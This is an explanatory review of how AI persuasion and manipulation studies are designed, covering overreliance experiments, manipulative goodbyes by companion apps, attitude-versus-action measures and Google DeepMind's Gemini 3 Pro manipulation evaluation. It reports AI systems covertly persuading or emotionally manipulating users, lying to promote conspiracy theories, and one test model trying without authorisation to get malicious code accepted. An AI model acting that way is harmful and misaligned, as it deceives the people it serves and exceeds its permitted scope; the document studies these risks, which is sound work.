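People without expertise tend to rely more on an AI, especially as the task gets harder. A trial in which crowdworkers interpret medical scans will therefore probably overstate how far radiologists would follow the same advice. It may be a fair guide to how a patient would respond to a chatbot's advice about her own scan, since she knows as little as the crowdworkers do. She has much more at stake, but the evidence that higher stakes prevent overreliance is weak.

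Researchers who simulate an AI can control its errors, but those errors may not resemble a real system's. A real model might fail mainly on one type of question, and an experienced user could learn to check its answers to those questions. If the simulated errors are spread randomly across questions, participants have no such pattern to learn, and the trial may underestimate how well people can adapt.

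Researchers had an earlier form of this problem when testing whether explanations helped people use AI. Many gave participants a proxy task, such as predicting what the AI would decide, instead of a decision to make with its help. Buçinca and colleagues found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020) that results from such tasks did not predict results from real decisions. Participants in most current reliance trials make the final decision themselves, so proxy tasks are now a smaller concern than the choice of participants and topic.

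### Advice with and without feedback

People can learn that an adviser is unreliable only if they find out when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much this matters. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

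In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and it argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Depending on the group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured whether the participant switched to its answer.

The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison because the researchers randomly decided who would learn the correct answer after each conversation. For the final question, they chose one that the participant had answered correctly with great confidence, 95% on average. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer. Among the students who talked with it, these shares switched:

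| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each answer | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people followed a helpful adviser much more often than an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the two rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All four figures are rates of following wrong advice. Feedback made people less likely to follow an adviser that had always been wrong, but more likely to follow a previously reliable adviser when it was wrong. Someone who has seen a system succeed four times has good reason to trust it the fifth time, which is when a rare mistake or a deliberate deception does most harm.

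A researcher could defend either row as realistic. A programmer who runs code a chatbot wrote often sees at once whether it works. A person who asks whether to confront her sister may never find out whether the advice was good, and someone choosing a pension may wait 30 years to find out. Jones and colleagues argue that prompt and unambiguous feedback is probably the exception, particularly where overreliance is most worrying. But their two conditions are extremes, and many users get hints that are late, partial or hard to interpret. The experiments did not test how much people learn from such hints.

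Whether participants receive feedback can determine what a trial appears to show, and neither design is the cautious choice in every case. If a developer wants to know whether people would notice that a system had become consistently unreliable, a trial with feedback would give a reassuring figure of 21%, compared with 48% without feedback. If the concern is a normally accurate system that occasionally deceives, the trial with feedback would give the more worrying figure, 67% compared with 38%.

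The choice of question matters as much as the feedback. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence about the final question. With feedback, 95% followed the helpful adviser and 61% followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the rates were 90% and 89%. People usually consult a chatbot about things they do not know, so in this respect these participants are closer to ordinary users than the confident ones in the third experiment.

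The design probably also exaggerates reliance because the adviser always opposed the participant's answer in the last conversation, which left much room for change. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, participants' confidence moved 53 points towards the adviser's answer when the adviser disagreed with them and 8 points away from it when the adviser agreed. A chatbot that often agrees with its user would change far fewer minds than the adviser did in the final conversations.

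The researchers also told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and excluded 17 people from the third experiment for consulting outside sources. This isolates the adviser's influence but prevents participants from checking bad advice as they ordinarily could. If 30% of users would check an answer and always catch the error, and were otherwise like everyone else, the 48% would fall to about 34% (0.7 × 48%). The drop would be smaller if people checked only answers they already doubted.

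The consent form mentioned deception and the instructions said that the adviser might be wrong, which should have made participants more careful. Participants may also have trusted an unfamiliar adviser less than a chatbot they used every day. Yet trust was high from the beginning, though Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and build up. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and Prolific workers, the AI persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI later identified it as an AI, so they may have carried over their trust in other chatbots.

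Unfamiliarity with the adviser therefore did not keep reliance low in these experiments, but they covered only five short conversations in one sitting, so reliance over longer use could be different.

### Imagined companions and real ones

Manipulation is harder to stage than bad advice, so researchers sometimes ask people to imagine it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined the same manipulative responses to a user's goodbye in real apps, live conversations and an imagined scenario. The companion might reply "You're leaving already?", claim that it exists only for the user, or hint that it has one more thing to say.

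The team first checked whether such replies occur in practice. They sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to 37.4% of the goodbyes on average, and the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none. GPT-4o played the users and said goodbye after only four exchanges of messages. The audit is therefore good evidence about what these apps send to new users, but it provides no evidence about how people react.

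Researchers paid 1,161 people to chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. The software then told participants to choose a goodbye from a list, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. On average, people who received the neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds, those who read that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds, and those who read that Jessie had grabbed their arm stayed for 63 seconds.

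The study told these participants to say goodbye after they had earned their fee, so they had not decided to leave on their own. A real user may be leaving because dinner is ready, which would make her harder to detain. She may also have talked with her companion every night for a year. The message "I exist solely for you" had the smallest effect on time spent, at 42 seconds, and guilt did not explain any of the results. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that guilt needs a closer relationship than a brief chat can create. If so, the message could have a much stronger effect on users who are attached to their companion.

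The last experiment involved no conversation. Researchers asked 1,137 people to "imagine that you are using an AI companion app", showed them a user's goodbye followed by either a neutral reply or one of the same manipulative replies, and asked how they would feel about the app. Intention to stop using it averaged 46 on a 100-point scale after the neutral reply, 74 after the reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the hint about one more thing to say. The difference between 43 and 46 was not statistically significant.

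The reply that held people longest in a live chat therefore made people who only imagined the chat no more inclined to leave the app than an ordinary goodbye did. The two results are compatible, because the live chat measured the next few minutes and the imagined scenario measured future use. But someone who had only the scenario results could easily conclude that the hint was harmless. Readers of the scenario did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so the scenario measured their judgement of the tactic but missed its effect on behaviour.

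The neutral reply may also have hidden a small difference. It was a warm goodbye in the live chats but the curt "Okay. That's all for now" in the imagined scenario. A colder neutral reply could make people like the app less, and so make the manipulative replies look better by comparison.

As in political persuasion, the overall effect depends on how often people encounter the tactics. In logs from two chatbots and an earlier study, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, and 37.4% of goodbyes receive a manipulative reply, such replies occur in about 4% to 9% of conversations. The five tactics added an average of 44 seconds in the live experiment, which would be only 2 to 4 seconds when averaged over all conversations.

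Some users are affected more than that average suggests. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and did so in over 50% of the most engaged ones. At that rate, nearly one conversation in five would end with a manipulative reply. The heaviest users would meet these tactics most often, and studies that pay participants for a single chat with an unfamiliar AI represent those users least well.

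## Reported attitudes, later attitudes and actions

Most AI persuasion trials use participants' ratings of their own attitudes on a slider as the main outcome. Suppose a participant rates her support for a housing policy at 50, talks with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rates her support at 58. She may have come to think better of the policy, but she may also have moved the slider out of politeness, read the question differently the second time, or answered while the chatbot's arguments were still fresh in her mind.

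### What a moved slider shows

A participant whose belief has changed should give a similar answer next month and be readier to act on it, while one who was only being polite will give her old answer to the next person who asks. Participants can be polite in this way without guessing the study's hypothesis, because some people find it unpleasant to disagree.

A change in a participant's answer is harder to classify when it comes from a clearer reading of the question. She may have first taken "new housing" to mean tower blocks, then learned from the chatbot that the policy covers only loft conversions. This information might affect her vote, but her opinions of tower blocks and loft conversions have not changed.

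People who rarely think about a subject tend to answer from whatever comes to mind, which just after the conversation is mostly the chatbot's arguments. These answers are sincere but may not last. Alternatively, someone who sees the same question again may assume that the researchers want new information and rate the argument instead of the policy, as McDonald and Hanmer (2023) suggest in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*.

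Participants' own accounts are a poor guide to why their answers changed. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, asked people whether their view had changed since an earlier question. Of the roughly 30% who had given a different answer the second time, half said their view was about the same, and another 10.9% reported a change in the opposite direction from the actual one. Someone who had changed an answer to please the researchers would presumably know this and report the change, which suggests that deliberate politeness was not the main cause. Many of the changes were probably random variation, which affects both arms of an experiment alike. However, these participants had only read short texts, and politeness may be more common after a conversation.

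The same movement can also mean different things at different points on the scale. In the published referee reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a study of chatbots and elections, one referee wrote that a two-point concession means little from someone who started at 100. Two others noted that 50 on a scale running from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump could mean equal support, equal dislike or a lack of interest in both.

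### Asking the same question twice

A first rating can influence the second. Our participant may stay near 50 to appear consistent, which would hide some of the persuasion. Or she may take the repeated question as an invitation to revise her answer, which would exaggerate the effect of the persuasion.

Political scientists disagree about which tendency is stronger. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and concluded that asking people both before and after tends to give the same results as asking only afterwards, but much more precisely. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 1,000 people if they ask only afterwards, but 200 to 600 if they also ask beforehand. Many researchers have since cited the paper to justify asking twice.

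Jordan and colleagues then tested the claim on a larger scale. They gave 13,163 American adults six short experiments on subjects such as foreign aid and genetically modified food. They asked each person the question once in two randomly chosen experiments and twice in the other four. Asking twice reduced the measured effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval: 11.5% to 28.5%). Putting more questions between the two ratings did not lessen this reduction. If anything, the effects became slightly smaller.

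McDonald and Hanmer found the opposite. They gave Americans arguments about making Washington, D.C. a state and about letting the government negotiate drug prices, and measured how the share who supported each policy changed.

| Argument | Asked only afterwards | Asked before and after |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 points | +9.5 points |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals | −2.2 points | −9.2 points |
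| Negotiation could limit access to new drugs | −23 points | −51 points |

The differences between designs in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the difference in the third row is far too large for that. A pollster who asked the question twice would have concluded that one argument could make a very popular policy unpopular, but 72% of the people asked only once still supported it.

Differences in design may explain why the studies conflict. McDonald and Hanmer offered only two answers, for or against, so people with mild doubts could express them only by switching sides. They also had no group that answered again without reading an argument, so their larger figures include any change caused by repetition alone. The control arm of an AI persuasion trial usually serves as such a group, but participants in the treatment arm hear a forceful argument and then answer the same question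 again, as in the drug-price experiment. Asking twice could still bias the trial in either direction. Researchers could find the direction by randomly assigning half the participants to skip the first rating.

Even if asking twice does shrink effects, it may still be the better choice. Suppose the true effect is 5 points and asking twice reduces it to 4. In a small trial, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 2 points if researchers ask once and 1 point if they ask twice, roughly the improvement that Jordan and colleagues found. The total error combines bias and chance:

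total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

This gives a total error of 2 points for asking once and √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points for asking twice. With 16 times as many participants, both standard errors fall to a quarter, and the total error becomes 0.5 points for asking once and about 1.03 for asking twice. The largest AI trials, with tens of thousands of participants, therefore gain the least from a first rating, at least when they estimate an overall average.

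Some designs go further and put each participant through both conditions. In an AI trial, half the participants might talk with chatbot A, rate a policy, talk with chatbot B and rate it again, while the other half meet B first. The danger is carryover, in which the first conversation still influences the second rating. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that averaging the two rounds gives

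estimate = true effect + ½ × (carryover from B − carryover from A)

If A is truly 4 points more persuasive than B, and A adds 3 points to the next rating while B adds 1, the estimate is 4 + ½ × (1 − 3) = 3 points. If A and B added the same amount to the next rating, the estimate would still be 4 points.

Researchers often test for a difference in carryover and average the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than a test of the treatment effect in the first round alone, so it can easily miss a difference that matters. When they added an artificial difference to real data, the test failed to detect it. They also re-examined significant results from eight papers and found that plausible carryover would rarely overturn them. This suggests that the direction of such results is fairly reliable, though the size of the effects is less certain.

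### Effects that last

A later rating is better evidence of changed belief than an immediate one. The best-known example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reports experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with the model, knowing it was an AI. The model argued against their theory and addressed their evidence in the treatment arm, and discussed a neutral topic in the control arm.

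In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment arm than in the control arm. Among treated participants, 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control arm. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment arm. Costello and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change from their ratings right after the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, an effect of 12.7 points would remain.

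Changes in opinions of politicians were less durable. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the paper's referees, put the shift at two to three points out of 100 in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The shift came mostly from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 towards Harris, while a chatbot arguing for a voter's preferred candidate had little effect. About 34% of the shift, or roughly one point, remained after 41 days.

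Two trials described earlier also questioned participants again, and the share of the effect that survived varies widely.

| Subject | Immediate effect | Delay | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 16.8 points | 2 months | No significant decline |
| US presidential candidates | 2–3 points | 41 days | About 34% |
| College fees for undocumented immigrants | About 13 points | 1 month | About 38% |
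| British policies | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | About 15% |

These trials differ in too many ways to show how fast AI persuasion fades in general. One plausible reason the effect lasted longer in Costello and colleagues' trial is that the chatbot rebutted specific evidence, and users may have seen nothing afterwards that restored their confidence in that evidence. Voters in an election campaign hear the other side's case again within days.

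If a shift in reported attitudes lasts two months, some explanations for it become unlikely. Few people will still have a chatbot's arguments fresh in their minds, and a passing wish to be polite to it should have gone. But the shift may have come from understanding the question better, and that can last indefinitely without any change in what the person values.

Demand effects can also last until the follow-up. The same researchers ask the same question again, so participants who remember what answer they seemed to want can repeat it. The wish to be consistent first tied people to the opinion they held before the conversation, but at the follow-up it ties them to the one they reported afterwards. Many of Jordan and colleagues' participants misjudged their own changes within a single survey, so few people are likely to remember an exact rating after two months, though they could still remember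 telling the researchers that the chatbot had changed their mind.

When an effect fades, the lost part was not necessarily an artifact. The voters whose ratings drifted back may have given polite answers at first, or the chatbot may have persuaded them before they forgot its arguments or heard better ones. The remaining effect is a reasonable lower limit on the real initial effect only if we assume the follow-up was free of demand effects.

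Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking with the pro-Trump one. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the differences for each candidate ranged from about 6 to 10 points. A stated vote is closer to an action than a rating of support, but it commits the person to nothing. One referee objected that the study had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations.

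### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured actions directly. In two experiments, they collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults on Prolific. They randomly matched each participant with one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Real organisations sponsored the petitions, whereas some tests of manipulation have used invented charities.

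Participants first rated their support for the petition and its sponsor on seven-point scales. In the treatment arms, a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. In the control arm, participants talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling or fluoride. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. Participants then rated their support again and could sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

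The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers asked about signing only once, so the dispute over repeated questions doesn't affect these results.

The effects on money and effort were smaller. In the first experiment, treated participants gave the organisation 8p more of their study bonus, which ranged from 50p to £4. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Treated participants made 2.3 more clicks than the control arm, but that difference was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty. At the end, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation rather than switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, treated participants were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the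 organisation.

Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where chatbots mainly shifted the preferences of a candidate's opponents and raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting. A trial that measures only opinions will miss cases where a chatbot moves existing supporters to act.

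### Whether signing is free of demand

Signing a petition puts a person's name to a cause and brings emails after the study has ended, so participants had a reason to refuse that they would not have with a rating scale. But they could limit the inconvenience by using a spare email address or unsubscribing the next day. The petition also appeared in a window inside a paid study, just after a conversation in which an AI had tried to get them to sign. The control arm had much less reason to think that anyone wanted a signature, so demand effects could account for some of the difference between the arms.

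The second experiment compared eight strategies, including emotional appeals, detailed plans for acting, and facts about the issue. Each raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points. If very different conversations have similar effects, much of the increase may come from something they share, such as pressure to sign.

Pressure of this kind can also occur outside a study. A campaign's chatbot would urge people to sign too, and some would agree because it had asked. The artifact is only the part that depends on the research setting, such as a wish to help the researchers or an assumption that they had vetted the petition. The models' task was to secure a signature, so the donations suggest that participants did more than comply with a request. But someone who has just signed may also donate to be consistent. Researchers could use the demand bounds described earlier to estimate how much the research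 setting contributes, but the problem of paid exposure would remain.

### Whether attitudes predict actions

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked whether the conditions that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of persuasive instructions), the correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

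Neither figure is precise, because each condition contributes only one data point, however many people took part in it. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 with 15 conditions, and from about −0.60 to 0.79 with eight. The experiments are therefore compatible with no relationship, a fairly strong positive one or a moderate negative one.

Chance errors within each condition add to the problem. The first experiment had roughly 430 people per condition, so each signing rate could be off by nearly 5 percentage points. The second had about 1,000 people per strategy, which reduced the error to at most about 3 points, but the strategies' effects on signing spanned only 7.5 points. Errors of this size pull a correlation towards zero even when the underlying relationship is strong.

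The results for factual information are better evidence than the correlations that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. The effects on signing were almost equal, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, giving information was the most effective approach for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. These comparisons pool many more people than any single point in the correlations, and they agree across two samples.

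The correlations also do not show whether a person who changes her mind is more likely to sign. That could be true within every condition even if the conditions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. The experiments cast doubt on using attitude trials to rank models or tactics by how effectively they get people to act. A developer who tested only attitudes might restrict the fact-heavy approach and overlook one that gets more people to sign.

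### Different outcomes under one name

Reviews of the field often combine different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates, which used six different outcomes.

| Outcome | Estimates | What it records |
|---|---|---|
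| Attitude change | 4 | Movement in an opinion |
| Policy support | 3 | Support for a policy |
| Perceived message effectiveness | 2 | How persuasive a message seems |
| Scaled agreement | 1 | Agreement with a claim |
| Behavioural intention | 1 | What people say they will do |
| Compliance rate | 1 | Choosing the quiz answer a persuader promoted |

Two of the estimates don't measure a change of mind. A reader may judge a vaccination message persuasive because she thinks it would work on other people, or because she already agrees with it. Only the last row reports behaviour, which was answering a quiz. Hölbling and colleagues recognised that some outcomes are closer to real change than others, and where a study had several, they chose the closest.

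The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. This could mean that AI and humans are equally persuasive on every outcome, or that AI does better on some and worse on others. The results varied a great deal, and about 76% of the variation was due to real differences between studies. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the type of conversation or the subject explained this variation, but they did not test the type of outcome. Only one of the 12 estimates was of behaviour, so such a test could not have shown whether AI is better than people at getting others to act.

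## What tests of AI manipulation before release can show

A developer testing a model for manipulation must decide what counts as an effect, what to compare the model with, and how large an effect is too large. Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro gives enough detail to examine the first two decisions closely. The company published it in March 2026, expanding a smaller study that had informed the model's release in November 2025.

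### How the Gemini 3 Pro study worked

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three arms. In the two treatment arms, participants talked with Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues in one arm and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other. The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. People in the control arm turned over six cards that favoured one side.

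Afterwards, participants rated their view again and received two offers, only the second of which cost them money. The amounts below are for Britain.

| Subject | What participants rated | Free offer | Offer that cost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Stake an extra £1 on the chosen split |
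| Health | Preference between two supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

The researchers turned the ratings into two yes-or-no measures. People who began on the opposite side from the one being promoted "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of 50. Everyone else "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the promoted end of the scale. These measures are easy to read, but whether a change counts depends on where a person started as well as how far they moved. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 49 does not. To count as strengthened, a person who starts at 90 needs to gain 5 points, and one who starts at 50 needs to gain 25.

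### What the model changed

The percentages below come from the study's counts, with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: view flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
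| Finance: staked the extra money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: view flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more views than the cards did. They had a significant effect on what people did with money only in finance. They also raised petition signing from 34% with the cards to about 40%, but had no significant effect on requests to see an adviser. In health, the version told to manipulate flipped more views than the cards did, while the version given only a goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did.

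### How strong cards shrink an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report these comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the odds in an AI arm divided by the odds in the card arm. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally common in both arms.

For strengthened views, the model told to manipulate had these results:

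finance: (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = 0.963 ÷ 0.202 = 4.76

health: (333 ÷ 234) ÷ (315 ÷ 231) = 1.42 ÷ 1.36 = 1.04

The model strengthened a larger share of views in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Its ratio was lower in health because the health cards strengthened 58% of views and the finance cards only 17%. A reader who saw only the ratios would wrongly conclude that the model was powerful in finance and useless in health. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the model's 49% would have given a ratio of 0.71 (0.963 ÷ 1.36), and the cards would have looked more persuasive than the model.

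The health cards were reviews by people who had tried the supplements, one of whom reported that inflammation was almost gone by lunchtime, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. The personal stories may have been more convincing.

Strong cards are only part of the explanation, because the model flipped fewer views in health than in finance (55% against 65%). Participants also rated the model less favourably there. On a five-point scale, those who talked to the version given only a goal rated its knowledge at 2.78 in health and 4.06 in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on medical subjects made the model less flexible.

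Odds ratios can also make an effect sound larger than it is. In finance, the share of people who staked their extra money rose from 52% to 62%, an increase of about a fifth. The odds ratio is 1.52, which a reader could mistake for an increase of about a half.

### What the conversation added

A participant in an AI arm wrote at least five messages and received a reply to each, while a participant in the control arm read six short texts. The difference between the arms therefore includes any effects of conversation itself, such as having to put one's view into words and being able to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking with the model may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. If so, some of the large effect in finance came from better understanding, which arguably should not count towards a risk of manipulation.

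The cards are a reasonable control if the question is what a partisan chatbot adds to partisan reading matter. They can't show what a covert goal adds to an ordinary chatbot. For that, the study needed an arm in which Gemini discussed the same funds or policies and simply helped people decide. The researchers did create such a condition in simulated conversations, with a second model playing the user, but did not try it on people. (Other control arms come up under "Study designs that reduce artifacts".)

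### Invented products and small bets

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, so participants were not allowed to leave the browser window to look them up. This rule also prevented them from checking what the model told them. An investor at home could search for a fund's name, and finding no results would be a strong warning sign.

Because the products were invented, people also had no existing loyalty to them, which probably made their preferences easier to change. The final study in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a real charity, Save the Children, and the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for it. AI can evidently raise money for a cause that people know, though these donors had agreed to take part in a study.

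In the finance experiments, staking the extra £1 was an attractive bet regardless of the model's responses. Participants believed that a simulation would double the money, leave it unchanged or halve it. Someone who thought doubling and halving equally likely would expect to gain by staking it, which may be why half of the card arm did so. The money also went into whatever split the participant had chosen, not necessarily the one Gemini had recommended. A conversation that only made people more confident about investing would therefore also have raised the share who staked the £1.

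In each pair of options, neither was clearly wrong. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left some users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. Akbulut and colleagues define the outcome of manipulation as harmful only if the change is against the person's interests, so the experiments could show that people had changed their minds but not whether the outcome was harmful.

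### Manipulation or ordinary persuasion

The social scientist Felix Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion and manipulation are easily confused. The outcomes in the Gemini study include both.

The difference between the two AI arms is a better measure of what manipulation added. On policy, the arms differed by about 1 percentage point in the share of participants whose views strengthened and 3 points in the share whose views flipped. Neither difference was significant, although the AI told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies and the other AI used them in 8.8%.

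In the health conversations, the version told to manipulate strengthened participants' views 9 percentage points more often than the other version and reversed them 14 points more often. But participants also rated it as more knowledgeable and more helpful. The instruction may have led a model that usually gives cautious answers to say more, in which case the extra changes in views might not have come from manipulation. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so it is not known how much more the model manipulated people in the health or finance conversations.

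Even the policy counts are uncertain, because they rely on an AI judge to identify the cues. The judge was right on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, experts' agreement with the judge was only slightly above chance, and their agreement with ordinary raters was no better than chance. A precise count of manipulative replies is hard to interpret if people can't agree on which replies are manipulative.

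With simulated users, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a goal. Both rates were at least twice those with real people, so a developer who tested only with simulated users would have overestimated how often the model manipulates real people.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of deception more directly. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie substantially raised belief in the theory. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory, so false claims accounted for much of the persuasive effect. The Gemini study could not have detected this by counting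 changes of mind.

### The harm that researchers may not cause

The European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethics committee would let researchers cause significant harm to test whether a model can cause it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small sums of money, and ended the study with a video, a written explanation and a quiz to make sure participants understood the deception.

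This limit affects the treatment as well as the outcome, because the researchers could give the model more aggressive instructions in simulated conversations than was acceptable with real people. The human experiments therefore tested a less manipulative model than a criminal might build.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that minor effects are worth measuring because a small harm to each person can add up to a large one for society. This is true of slightly slanted political advice given to millions of people. The argument is less convincing for harms that are serious for each victim, such as losing one's savings, because a person who risks a spare pound in an experiment might not risk her pension.

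Researchers can go a little further if they can undo the effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues strengthened some participants' belief in a false theory, then found that a correction reversed the change. Researchers can correct a mistaken belief in the same session, but they could not rely on an explanation afterwards to repair the harm if an experiment led someone to stop taking a medicine or cut off her family.

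### Whether such studies overstate the risk

The results may overstate how much the model would manipulate people after release. Participants had to exchange at least five messages with a model that many would otherwise have ignored, and they had little to lose by agreeing with it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI systems were as persuasive as studies suggest, there should be visible results by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. He finds none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly concludes that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab.

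Requiring participants to view the material matters less in the Gemini study than in a trial that measures change from a neutral starting point, because the control group also had to turn over every card. The odds ratio removes any effect of this requirement that was equal in both groups. But requiring people's attention probably helps a chatbot more than a card, which takes only a few seconds to read. The ratio also doesn't correct for how few people would choose to start the conversation.

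Tadepalli's argument is good evidence against large effects on whole populations, because a chatbot that moved national opinion by 10 points would be hard to miss. The argument is much weaker evidence against small or targeted effects. If a campaign's chatbot strongly influenced the few voters who talked to it, the national average would move too little for an opinion poll to detect. People who have been manipulated also may not know it.

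The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists real attempts to influence people using AI: fake job applicants linked to governments, extremist recruitment and multilingual propaganda. In one of the institute's own tests, a model working on a cybersecurity problem tried, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute acknowledges that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

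### Whether they understate it

The opposite argument is that a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is too little time for manipulation to work. A fraudster may spend weeks gaining someone's trust before mentioning money. In the Gemini experiments, each participant had one text conversation, and none of the experiments covered companionship, romance or mental health, where trust matters most.

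Participants may also have been suspicious, and a clear warning can reduce a measured effect by up to about half (see "Participants who know they are watched or have been warned"). This concern does not apply very well to the Gemini study, because its finance and health participants thought they were testing a new investment or health platform and so had little reason to suspect its advice.

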